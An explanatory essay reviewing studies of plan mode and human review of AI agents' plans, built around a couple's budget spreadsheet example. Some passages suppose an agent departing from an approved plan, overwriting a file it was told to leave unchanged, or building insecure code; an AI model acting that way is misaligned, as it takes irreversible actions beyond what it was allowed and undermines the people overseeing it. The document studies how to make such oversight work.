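Agents sometimes have good reason to depart from a plan, because it reflects only what its writer knew at the time. Suppose the couple's bank records include transfers between their own accounts. An agent that follows the instruction "import the bank records" exactly will count money moved into savings as spending. It can discover the transfers only by opening the records.

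One remedy is to learn more before writing the plan, as the planners in *DCAS* could with their 500 turns of exploration. Another is to plan for surprises. The handwritten plan for the bottle and the lamp has the agent exchange only the items the customer finally confirms if the customer changes the request.

Difficult work probably produces more surprises. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues, compliance with the plan fell by 13% on average. The agents spent much of their effort alternating between finding code and changing it, and often didn't reach the final tests. This result rests on only 31 issues, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model could solve. They recommend using compliance to detect when an agent is going wrong, and advise against training agents to maximise it.

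### Requirements that planning doesn't uncover

The experiments on software issues start from a fairly full description of the problem. A new application leaves much more for the agent to decide, so there are more unstated requirements that planning could expose. Datadog's *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026) tested whether plan mode leads to safer code. Datadog sells the software that was used to scan the code for security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that code from AI agents needs checking whichever mode produced it.

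The researcher asked three agents to build a portal where people can log in and upload, search and comment on documents. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 5, Cursor with its own Composer 2.5 model, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each built the portal once in its default mode and once in plan mode. When an agent offered a choice during planning, the researcher took the recommended or top option, so this is close to a test of planning without human review.

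All six applications let any logged-in user open any other user's documents. The request hadn't said who should be able to see a document, and none of the agents asked during planning. They raised questions about how to build the portal, such as which software framework to use and where to host it, but missed a very important one about what it should do. The household's agent could make the same mistake by asking which chart library to use but not when the couple get paid.

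On other flaws, the effect of plan mode varied:

- **Sonnet 5** added a stage for strengthening security, but the planned version's download button didn't work.
- **Composer 2.5** did worse with a plan. If the site's owner forgot to set a secret key, the application used one written in its code, which would let an attacker pose as an administrator.
- **GPT-5.5** stopped exposing password-reset codes, as its default version did under some settings, but introduced subtler faults.

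Datadog reports no meaningful correlation between plan mode and safer code. With one application per model in each mode, the test could have detected only a very large effect, and repeating it with the same settings might have given different results. Counting flaws is also a poor guide to safety. Datadog's scanner found 29 problems in Composer's default version and two in the planned one, but the researcher judged the planned version the least secure of the six applications because of the secret key.

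The shared flaw is more informative because it appeared in all six applications. The researcher concludes that models seem unable to work out such access rules on their own. One request isn't enough to support such a general claim, and some portals are meant to let everyone read everything. But the result does suggest that asking for a plan doesn't remove the need to ask about its assumptions.

### What approval is worth if the agent departs from the plan

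When the couple approve a plan, they usually care about some steps much more than others. They won't mind if the agent imports the bank records before it creates the sheets instead of afterwards. But if the agent overwrites last year's file after they approved "leave last year's file unchanged", their approval has failed to protect what they most wanted to keep.

A compliance score like the one in *From Plan to Action* may not distinguish these cases. It records which kinds of step an agent took and in what order, so creating a new file and overwriting the old one could both count as "build the workbook". The score would therefore penalize a harmless change in the order of steps but might give full marks to an agent that destroyed the original file.

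The value of an approved step therefore depends on what happens if the agent ignores it. In the earlier example, correcting the budget period before the work began saved the couple 18 minutes on average. If there is a 90% chance that the agent will keep to the correction, the correction still saves them about 16 minutes on average. They would lose ten hours if the agent overwrote last year's file, so even a 2% chance of that means an average loss of 12 minutes. Approving a step may also make them less watchful, because they think they have dealt with the matter.

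The couple can rely on a plan for things that are easy to fix, such as the number of categories. To protect last year's file, they also need a copy of it or a block on edits.

The agent has good reason to make the remaining departures from the plan, such as excluding the transfers to savings. It could pause, name the step it would change and explain what it found, so that the couple have one sentence to consider instead of a whole plan. Claude Code's auto mode works against this by discouraging clarifying questions.

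## What happens when people review a plan

When a couple turn on plan mode for their budget, the agent asks them questions, so they may tell it that they budget from payday to payday. They read the plan before any work starts, so they may notice that its last step would overwrite last year's file. They probably also feel more in control than if the agent had started straight away. If they are pleased with plan mode afterwards, any of these could be the reason.

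These effects don't have to occur together. The couple can answer every question helpfully and then approve a plan with a mistake in it. They can also feel in control just because they saw a plan, even if they changed nothing and missed the mistake. In that case, plan review (reading, correcting and approving the plan) may do harm because they will trust the finished workbook more than they should.

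### Editing plans for six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people correct faulty plans by having 248 people work with an agent on tasks such as setting alarms and booking flights. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and used simulated services, so nobody's money was at risk.

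Each person belonged to one of four groups and did all six tasks:

| | Agent carries out the plan alone | Person checks each action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person can't change the plan | 63 people | 64 people |
| Person can edit the plan | 61 people | 60 people |

People allowed to edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split its steps. Those who checked each action could approve it, comment on it or choose a different one. Everyone could earn a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

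The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was sound and three where it was faulty. They scored each plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered the whole request and included every detail the agent needed. Each range in the table covers both the groups that checked the agent's actions and the groups that didn't.

| Task | Plan quality as written | Plan quality after editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
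| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency (faulty plan) | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Repay a credit card (faulty plan) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Book a TV repair (faulty plan) | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Set alarms (sound plan) | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Book flights (sound plan) | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Arrange a trip to Japan (sound plan) | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

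Editing improved only the currency exchange plan, and nearly nine in ten results for that task were still wrong. On average, it made the TV repair plan and all three sound plans worse. Editing clearly affected the results in only two tasks, improving them for the currency exchange and worsening them for the alarms. In the other four, the differences could be due to chance.

People may have damaged the sound plans by tidying them. They used the delete button 394 times, the button for adding a step 183 times and the button for splitting a step 126 times. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed. But the agent relied on those details to fill in times, dates and account numbers, so a person who cut a step that looked redundant could easily remove something the agent needed.

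#### Trust that ignored plan quality

He and colleagues also asked each person whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted an answer as *calibrated* if the person trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less. Between 75% and 97% of answers about the three sound plans were calibrated, depending on the task and group, compared with between 3% and 27% of answers about the three faulty ones.

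Someone who trusted all six plans, three sound and three faulty, would judge 50% of them correctly. The two groups that couldn't edit plans averaged 50% and 51%, so they were about as accurate as someone who trusted every plan. Across all groups, the correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The researchers had expected that editing, like debugging a program, would make people more critical and so improve their judgement, but the groups that could edit also averaged 50%. They found the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and were less confident in the plans. Editing therefore made people more doubtful about plans in general but no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

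### Why the faulty plans looked right

He and colleagues think that people trusted the faulty plans because they were plausible. Each was neatly organised and covered most of the request. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement. The faults were also of a kind that is hard to see by comparing a plan with a request:

- **Currency exchange:** The request was to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both under one main step, but the agent could take only one action for each main step. It bought the euros and never sold the dollars.
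- **Credit card:** The request gave only the last five digits of the card. The plan had no step for looking up the full number.
- **TV repair:** The request was to book a repair and report the reservation number. The last step of the plan was to send the user that number, but the agent had no tool for this. In the run that the researchers print, it made the booking request twice.

The correct edit to the repair plan was to delete the last step, even though that step matched what the user had asked for. To see why, a person had to know which tools the agent had and remember the rule about one action per step. A tutorial explained the rule and a button listed the available actions, but it is still odd to expect someone who wants their television repaired to work this out.

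The couple face a different problem when they read "make one sheet for each calendar month", because they can see that this doesn't suit them without knowing anything about the agent's tools. People may therefore be better at catching a plan that conflicts with their own wishes than this experiment suggests. The experiment can't confirm this, because the participants worked from requests that somebody else had written and had no wishes of their own to compare with the plan.

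The scoring also makes people's judgement on the credit-card task look worse than it was. The plan scored 3, so anyone who trusted it counted as wrong. But people had been asked about the outcome, and most of those in the group that neither edited the plan nor checked the agent's actions were right. In that group, 79% trusted the plan, and the agent produced a correct result in 78% of the runs.

There is no such doubt about the currency plan, which failed every time. Among people who couldn't edit it, 89% of one group and 80% of the other trusted it.

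#### Mistakes that a plan can't reveal

The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, and about 81% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it. The agent then tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. When it worked alone from the unedited plan, it succeeded only 6% of the time. People who checked each action raised this to 23%. Nobody could have caught the mistake by reading the plan, because the agent made it while carrying the plan out.

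The plan scored 5 in 717 cases across all the tasks, but the result was still wrong in 235 of them, about a third. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but filled in a wrong detail. In most of the rest, it couldn't produce a valid action.

#### What still applies to newer agents

GPT-3.5-turbo was an old model when the study appeared, and current agents would probably avoid most of these failures. A coding agent such as Claude Code can take many actions to complete one step of a plan, so it could buy the euros and sell the dollars. It might also notice that it needed the full card number and look it up. An agent that can recover from a gap in the plan can probably recover from a clumsy edit too, so people's edits may do less damage today.

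The experiment also doesn't measure how often current agents write faulty plans, because the researchers deliberately selected tasks so that half the plans were faulty. If one plan in fifty is faulty, a couple who approve everything will usually be fine, though they may get out of the habit of checking the plans.

The age of the model has much less effect on how people read a plan. All participants saw the same prepared plan for a task, and any model or a person could have written it. A tidy plan with a wrong assumption looks like one with a right assumption, whichever model wrote it. Newer models may even write more convincing plans, but the experiment did not test this.

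### Asking people to look for assumptions

If people approve plans because they look orderly, a tool could direct their attention to the plan's assumptions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 214 people from Britain and the United States in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. A *cognitive forcing function* is a part of an interface that, like a surgeon's checklist, is meant to make people stop and think before they can continue.

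Participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. The researchers planted an error in each of three plans. The plan for analysing product reviews contained a wrong step, the one for reorganising the minutes of a council meeting lacked an essential step, and the one for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, so the drafts for these three tasks contained the same errors.

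After a first look at the plan and draft, people in different groups did different things:

- 60 people just clicked "Proceed".
- 45 people picked a step and answered a question about what the AI system had assumed when it chose that step.
- 50 people picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- 59 people did both exercises.

They then gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted error. People who had looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who had considered failures accepted it most often. The difference was larger than chance would easily explain. But neither group clearly differed from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the result is better evidence for choosing to look for assumptions over considering failures than for doing either.

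A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It gives people who looked for assumptions less than half the odds of accurate feedback that the "Proceed" group had. It also reverses the order of all four groups and makes tasks with planted errors look easier than those without. One would expect this pattern if the analysis had accidentally predicted wrong answers instead of right ones. If it did, it would support the assumptions exercise quite strongly, but Ghosh and colleagues say it predicts accuracy.

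The exercise did not seem burdensome. People rated it less mentally demanding than doing both exercises, though they rated the combination more helpful. So the exercise people find most helpful may not be the one that helps them catch the most errors.

Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people work through some of the tasks. Only four started with the plan. Five focused on the draft, and three used the plan as a reference. One person skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and realised that it relied on access to information the system didn't have.

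For the couple, one such question might be "What does step 2 assume about when you get paid?" In the experiment, GPT-4o wrote the possible answers, so an agent could produce such questions itself. But the agent couldn't ask about a choice it had overlooked.

#### Showing the assumptions instead

An agent could also list its assumptions so that people don't have to work them out. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) included such a list in a display for checking a web-browsing agent's work. They ran three studies with 12 people in each.

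In the first study, people could edit the agent's plan before it began. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts still ended with a wrong answer. People could read a long record of the agent's actions, but they found it tiring and missed small errors that changed the result.

The researchers then compared three summaries of finished work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around what the task required. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. This closely resembles what happened with the faulty plans in *Plan-Then-Execute*, though here people were judging finished work.

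The final display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it than with the original display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, too few to reliably detect a moderate improvement in accuracy. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the couple noticing "calendar months (assumed)" just because the agent has labelled it.

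#### How often people catch errors

There is still little evidence on how often people catch a mistake in a current agent's plan before work begins. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people had both the plan and the draft, so some may have found the error in the draft.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) has more recent figures, but for finished work. People asked an agent to do tasks such as adding up a member's charges, and the program it wrote contained a defect that produced no error message. They had to notice the defect, get it corrected and verify the new version, which they did in 27.8% of cases in the first round of the study and 51.4% in the second.

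We can't use these figures to estimate how often people catch mistakes in plans. A plan is shorter than a program and easier to read, but a person can run a program and see what it does with a refund. The couple can't run the sentence "Make one sheet for each calendar month." They have to imagine the result, which is likely to be hard for people who don't yet have a clear idea of what they want.

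### Answering questions before the work begins

Kumar and colleagues tested their plan mode for Excel with 24 people who already used spreadsheets and had some experience of AI tools. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each person did one task with plan mode and a similar one with an ordinary mode, in which the agent started editing immediately. Half made a personal budget and a personal schedule. The others used large tables of data to choose a film and a holiday.

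The researchers then counted the requirements people stated in the conversations, including changes and added details. The table shows the average number per task and what prompted people to state them.

| What prompted the requirement | Plan mode | Ordinary mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user thought of it unprompted | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| The agent asked a question | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| The user saw the plan | 0.7 | – |
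| The user saw the agent's edits to the spreadsheet | 1.3 | 3.1 |

In plan mode, people answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions and gave 44% of their requirements in those answers. They stated 14% after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 41% in ordinary mode. In plan mode, the couple might mention payday before the agent builds the sheets, rather than when they see the heading "January".

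The questions affected when people stated their requirements more than how many different ones they stated. People introduced about 6.5 new requirements per task in plan mode and 6.4 in ordinary mode. But they added more detail in plan mode, with an average of 2.0 follow-ups to earlier requirements, compared with 0.7 in ordinary mode. Most of these follow-ups were also replies to questions.

These results support asking questions, but they don't show that people also need a plan. The ordinary agent had instructions to start work at once, so it asked almost no questions. An agent that asked the same questions and then started work without showing a plan might have collected nearly as many requirements early on.

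#### More of the user's time, less computation

Tasks took an average of 10.4 minutes in plan mode and 8.8 in ordinary mode. People sent more messages in plan mode (5.3 compared with 3.6), but fewer of them were requests to change the spreadsheet (1.4 compared with 2.2). The agent also produced less text in plan mode (about 11,000 tokens per task compared with 17,000, counting its reasoning, messages and edits).

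Kumar and colleagues attribute the saving to having fewer corrections to make. That is probably part of the explanation, but the agent also built less in plan mode. The typical budget workbook had 4.5 tables in plan mode and 10.5 in ordinary mode, although the two contained similar kinds of information. Some of the saving may have come from leaving out tables, and the study didn't establish whether people would have wanted them.

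Whichever explanation is right, users spent about a minute and a half longer, and the agent did a third less work. That is a bad tradeoff if the user's time matters most and mistakes are quick to fix. It would make more sense for a task that takes an agent hours, but everyone in this study had to finish within 20 minutes.

#### Similar spreadsheets

The finished spreadsheets were similar in both modes. People used about the same number of columns to choose a film or holiday, and budgets made in ordinary mode had only slightly more features. Of the 24 people, 22 said they were very satisfied with their spreadsheet from plan mode and 23 with the one from ordinary mode. Nineteen said the plan mode spreadsheet was what they were aiming for, and 20 said the same of the ordinary mode one.

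Kumar and colleagues suggest that planning helped people make spreadsheets that fitted their goals better. The lower number of corrections is consistent with this, but people's own ratings aren't. However, nearly everyone was satisfied in both modes, so the ratings left very little room for plan mode to do better. People also gave their ratings at the end of the session, when they might not yet have noticed some problems. For example, a household might discover only in the autumn that its budget has no place for the insurance bill.

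Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agent may have asked about things people would have mentioned anyway, or things it would have done by default. They add that people may have deferred to the agent. It chose which topics to ask about and then wrote a plan that most people left unchanged. If it never brought up yearly bills, neither its questions nor its plan would have reminded anyone of them.

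#### What people did with the plan

Ten of the 24 people changed the first plan they received. The other 14 approved it as it was. They may have had no reason to change it, especially since the agent had just asked them what they wanted. They may also have skimmed it and missed something. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so they couldn't tell careful approval from careless approval.

Reading the plan sometimes helped people think of a requirement. They stated 0.7 requirements per task after they saw it, or about 8% of the total in plan mode. This result doesn't show that people can catch a mistake in a plan, such as a step that contradicts an answer they have already given.

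### Feeling in control

Although the spreadsheets were similar, people preferred plan mode on almost every measure of creativity and collaboration. They felt they could communicate with the agent and steer it better. They also praised features that few of them used. Fourteen of the 24 praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps, but only two edited them directly in the panel where the plan appeared. Six used the button that runs only the first few steps.

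Kumar and colleagues argue that such controls are valuable even when nobody uses them. This is reasonable up to a point, since the couple might be more willing to hand over the whole workbook if they know they can stop the agent halfway. But the control is useful only if someone notices when to stop the agent.

#### Who preferred plan mode

People liked plan mode much more for making a budget or schedule than for choosing a film or holiday, where they were fairly neutral or sometimes leaned towards ordinary mode. They also preferred it more on the longer tasks. The nine people who stated more requirements than average at the start of both tasks tended to enjoy ordinary mode more. They had less need for an agent to draw out their requirements.

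Some people also preferred to work things out as they went along. Seven said ordinary mode made it easier or quicker to refine the spreadsheet, and one of them found it "more natural and freestyle". This fits research showing that people who write programs for themselves often discover their requirements by building. A couple like this might learn more from a rough sheet for March than from seven sentences about it.

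#### Reasons for caution

The tutorials in the study may have biased the comparison. Before using plan mode, people saw a demonstration of its special features, while ordinary mode had none to demonstrate. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this difference and plan mode's unfamiliar look could have affected people's opinions. The demonstration might have made plan mode seem more impressive, but the unfamiliar features might have put some people off.

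The questionnaire asked people to compare the two modes directly, which makes small preferences easy to see, but when they rated the spreadsheet from each mode separately, the ratings were almost identical. The study had only 24 participants, about half on each type of task, so the differences between groups are suggestive at best. Almost none of the participants had used an agent for spreadsheets before, so their preferences might change with practice.

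All the researchers worked at Microsoft, which based Excel's plan mode on their findings. They disclose their position as a possible source of bias. The study is more credible because they also report several results unfavorable to the product, including the similar spreadsheets and the longer sessions.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, by contrast, people who could edit plans felt less confident in them. The work involved may explain the difference, since people seem to prefer being offered control to having to use it. Their edits had to follow a strict format, in which a badly divided step could make the agent skip an action. In Excel, people could ignore the plan entirely or type a comment in ordinary language.

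#### When the plan replaces the check

A feeling of control becomes risky if people treat an approved plan as proof of what the agent did, because agents sometimes depart from their plans. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents and found a similar shortcut. The developers had difficulty reviewing agent-written code, and one way they coped was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

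Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers as aiming for efficient rather than perfect oversight. A plan is usually quicker to read than the code, so it could tempt people to take the same kind of shortcut. But 17 interviews can't show how common such shortcuts are. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and all of the developers regularly used agents.

The couple would have less excuse for relying on the plan. If they approved a plan to leave last year's file unchanged, they can open the folder and check whether the file has changed.

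### How to separate the effects

Kumar and colleagues changed several things at once. Plan mode added questions, a plan, and buttons for editing the plan and running part of it, so its popularity could be due to any of these. A larger experiment could add them one at a time:

| Group | Agent asks questions | User reads a plan | User can edit the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | No | No |
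| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If people in group 2 got better spreadsheets than those in group 1, the improvement would be due to the questions. Group 3 could do better still only if people had some way to act on what they read, such as stopping the agent or replying in the chat. Comparing group 4 with group 3 would show whether direct editing improves the spreadsheets further. It might only make people feel more in control.

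To measure how often people catch mistakes, the researchers would have to know what each person wanted before the agent was involved. They could privately ask each participant when their payday is, what they count as household spending, and whether anyone may change their old files. They could then add to some plans a step that conflicts with one of the person's answers, and record whether the person objects.

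People could judge such a step without knowing how the agent works, unlike the faulty currency plan. The test would also need some sound plans for comparison, because a person who objects to everything would catch every planted mistake.

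## Checking the work before, during or after it is done

If the couple don't notice that the plan has the wrong budget period, they can still catch the mistake later. They can approve each action as the agent requests it, look at the work in stages, or check the finished workbook.

| When they check | What they can see | What they can't see | Cost of an error found then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
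| Before each action | One action, such as writing to cells A1 to F40 | What the action is for | Almost nothing, because the agent hasn't acted yet |
| Before the work starts | The whole approach, in words | What the bank records contain, or how well the agent will carry out the plan | Rewriting a sentence |
| After each stage | A real piece of the result, such as January's sheet | The stages still to come | Redoing that stage |
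| At the end | The whole result | Many of the choices behind it | Redoing everything that depends on the error, and losing anything the agent overwrote |

*When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of how often agents should ask for confirmation, says the dominant strategy in current systems is a single check at the end. That suits a reliable agent doing a short task. In a longer task, an early mistake can spoil more work before anyone checks.

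### When reading a plan is worth the time

Suppose the couple can either approve a plan unread or read it first. Let

- *p* be the chance that the plan is wrong
- *d* be the chance that a reader notices, if it is wrong
- *C* be the rework this saves
- *R* be the time it takes to read the plan
- *h* be the chance that a reader spoils a sound plan
- *L* be the time lost if that happens

Reading saves *C* minutes only if the plan is wrong and the reader notices, so the average saving is *pdC*. It costs *R* minutes whether or not the plan is wrong. If the plan is sound, the reader may make it worse, as some people did when they tidied the plans in He and colleagues' experiment. That adds an average cost of (1 − *p*)*hL*. The average gain from reading is therefore

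*pdC* − *R* − (1 − *p*)*hL*

The table uses invented numbers. In every row, reading takes four minutes, and there is a 5% chance of spoiling a sound plan, which would waste 20 minutes.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | *C* (minutes) | Average gain (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Less observant reader | 0.2 | 0.3 | 60 | −1.2 |
| More reliable agent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60 | −1.9 |
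| Plan might destroy last year's file | 0.05 | 0.3 | 600 | 4.1 |

In the starting case, the couple save 6 minutes of rework on average, spend 4 minutes reading and lose 0.8 minutes through bad edits. They save time overall only if they would notice at least 40% of wrong plans. Researchers have hardly measured how often people notice wrong plans from current agents, so nobody can say whether reviewing every plan for an hour's work saves time.

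As agents improve, *p* should fall, and reviewing plans for small tasks will become less worthwhile. But people may also give better agents longer tasks, which raises *C*. Irreversible actions also raise *C*. In the last row, reading the plan is still worthwhile even though the plan is probably fine and the reader isn't very observant.

The formula assumes that the couple would eventually find and fix the mistake. If they wouldn't, *C* is the cost of keeping a budget that doesn't match their paydays.

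### What goes wrong with plans

An agent writes a plan before it has all the facts, so the couple can't catch every problem by reading it. For example, they might approve the step "import this year's bank records" without realizing that their bank lets them download only the last 90 days.

Planning can also make the result needlessly complicated. In *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, a blog article from March 2026, Kellogg describes giving 10 to 15 job applicants a programming exercise in which they could use AI tools. Those who spent longer planning produced longer and more complex implementations. He calls the correlation almost perfect but says he doesn't know the cause.

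Kellogg suspects that people and AI systems encourage each other to overcomplicate things. An agent that knows little about how people will use an application tries to prepare for every possible problem, and its elaborate proposals sound professional. In the budget example, it might propose live exchange rates, password protection and an inflation forecast. The couple might agree to all of them, since the agent is doing the work, and only later find that they can't maintain the workbook.

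The applicants' behaviour has other possible explanations. Those who planned longest may have wanted an elaborate design from the start, or may have been trying to impress an interviewer. Planning doesn't always add complexity. In Kumar and colleagues' Excel study, it was associated with simpler budget workbooks, perhaps because the agent had to keep its plans to seven short steps.

What people discuss while planning may matter more than how long they plan. Kellogg saw applicants get caught up in choosing technologies when they could have been telling the agent who would use the application and how robust it had to be. He adds that plan mode isn't inherently the problem. The couple could tell the agent that they want to spend ten minutes a week on the budget, then ask it to remove any step that doesn't help them get to payday.

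### Looking at the first part before building the rest

In *partial execution*, the agent carries out part of a plan, and the user looks at the result before deciding whether to change the rest. The couple might ask for January's sheet first. They may see at once that it covers the wrong dates, even if they had read "calendar month" without objecting. In Kumar and colleagues' plan mode, people stated nearly twice as many requirements after seeing the agent's edits as after seeing its plan.

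Suppose the couple have a 90% chance of noticing the wrong dates on the sheet, and looking takes two minutes. They lose five minutes' work on January but save the other 55. If the chance of a harmful correction is the same as before, the average gain is

0.2 × 0.9 × 55 − 2 − 0.8 = 7.1 minutes

This is more than the 1.2 minutes for reading the plan, mainly because the example assumes that people notice more when they look at a sheet. If they didn't, the gain would shrink to 2.7 minutes.

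#### How often to look

Mistakes can also enter later. If the agent copies each sheet from the one before, a mistake spreads until somebody catches it. Let *e* be the chance that a new mistake enters on any sheet, *c* the time it takes to redo a sheet, and *R* the time one check takes. If the couple check every *m* sheets and catch every mistake, each mistake spoils an average of (*m* + 1)/2 sheets. The average cost per sheet is

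*R*/*m* + *ec*(*m* + 1)/2

which is lowest when

*m* = √(2*R*/*ec*)

If a check takes two minutes, each sheet has a 5% chance of a mistake and redoing a sheet takes five minutes (these numbers are invented too), the best interval between checks is four sheets. Checking and redoing sheets would then take an expected 13.5 minutes for the year, compared with 27 for checking every sheet and 21.5 for checking only at the end. Because of the square root, the best interval would only double if the agent made a quarter as many mistakes. January's sheet is still worth checking separately, because it reveals the plan's assumptions.

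#### Revising a plan halfway through

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built partial execution into a document editor for scientific researchers. An agent proposes a plan for answering a question, such as how AI systems can gather feedback from people. The researcher can rewrite the steps, do some of them personally, and run them all at once or one at a time. If a step returns a list of papers, the researcher can remove the irrelevant ones before the next step uses the list. When a change makes the later steps obsolete, the agent proposes new ones.

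Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one task from their own work and a chat assistant, built on the same agent, for another. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat. The two didn't differ clearly in ease of use or usefulness. The researchers spent 34% of the session just reading output with Cocoa and 54% with the chat. They edited 28 of Cocoa's 86 steps.

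People often changed what they asked for next based on what they saw as the agent worked. One person limited a search to the publications they preferred and then revised the rest of the plan. Another saw the agent's summaries and added a step asking what to study next. Some ran one step at a time to avoid repeating later steps. Others let the agent continue while they read, since they could still go back.

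The study supports letting people revise plans as they go, but the chat assistant didn't show a plan at all. Cocoa's advantage could therefore come from the editable plan, the pauses between steps, or both. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with a plan editable only at the start would help separate these effects.

Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week. They took on more steps themselves than they had in the laboratory, especially strategic decisions and close reading. They also kept early results they trusted and changed only what came after. For brainstorming, a few people preferred to plan one step at a time, because they couldn't choose the next step until they had seen the result of the previous one. The couple may be in the same position with personal spending. They could ask for a month's transactions first and decide how to treat the bicycle when they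 see it.

### Following a spreadsheet agent step by step

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested more frequent checks with PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel. PISTA pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it explains what it did and shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells the formula fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of every cell.

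In an earlier trial, five of eight people hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict what else would change. When a correction affects later steps, PISTA therefore keeps the old version and builds a new one beside it. The couple could compare a year divided into calendar months with one divided into pay periods.

Sixteen people did one financial task with PISTA and a similar one with an ordinary agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Both systems ran on the same model.

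| Average result | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Words per prompt | 13 | 28 |
| Details in people's explanations of what the agent did | 4.4 | 2.9 |

People understood the agent's work better with PISTA, and their corrections were shorter because they didn't have to restate the whole task. But people met about the same share of the requirements. The difference in problems detected is small, and the count includes some that PISTA pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues say that people caught errors they would have missed at the end, but that claim is based largely on what participants reported.

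Participants also trusted PISTA more, so one of them "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in the work produces better-founded trust, but they didn't measure whether people trusted correct steps more than incorrect ones. With nearly half the requirements unmet, the extra trust may have been misplaced. The researchers measured effort partly by the number and length of prompts, which leaves out the time people spent reading each step.

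#### Finding the words for a correction

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that PISTA made it easier to find where a correction belonged, but that people still had trouble wording it. The same instruction gap can recur every time the agent pauses. The couple may see immediately that January's sheet has the wrong dates and write "start it on payday", but the agent still has to decide what to do in a month when the 25th falls on a Sunday and the salaries arrive on the Friday before.

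PISTA suggests edits, and its designers recommend more help of this kind. The agent could offer "start every sheet on the 25th" and "start every sheet when the salaries arrive", so the couple only have to choose. This account is Sabouri and colleagues' interpretation, because they didn't measure how hard people found it to word corrections. Suggestions may also lead people towards a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made.

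Sometimes people can correct the work by hand instead of describing the correction. The couple can type the right starting date into January's sheet and tell the agent to follow that example.

### Interrupting an agent as it works

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that lets people take over from an AI agent while it works in a web browser. The user can edit the agent's plan before it starts, watch the browser, pause the agent, click something themselves and hand the browser back. If the agent decides that the plan no longer works, it proposes a new one for approval.

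Twelve people tried it on three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Seven often edited the plan before the agent began, usually to add personal preferences. Ten changed something while the agent was running, with varying success. Four wanted to return to a completed step, change it and continue from there, as people can in Cocoa and PISTA.

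Watching an agent takes up the time people hoped to save. Many participants said they would rather let it work in the background, and one said that watching it constantly "defeats the whole purpose". An agent can help by showing people when a check may be worthwhile. In a separate test on websites, Mozannar and colleagues' agent took a median of 114 seconds on tasks it got right and 237 seconds on those it got wrong, so a run that is taking unusually long may be worth checking.

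People don't always act on problems they notice. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from somewhere other than the official website, but trusted it anyway. In the formula for plan review, *d* should therefore be the chance that a person notices a mistake and does something about it.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested the agent on 162 research questions. It answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each question, including a plan that a person had written for solving it. The agent asked for help on only 10% of the questions, but the simulated user also gave feedback on its plans and supplied the final answer on 18% of the questions, when the agent had none. The test therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the agent's requests for help.

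### Actions that nobody can undo

Checking January's sheet before the agent builds the rest works well because the agent can redo that sheet. But if the agent overwrites last year's file while building it, the check comes too late. Such mistakes are the best argument for having people approve some actions in advance, even if plans are a poor guide to the rest of the work.

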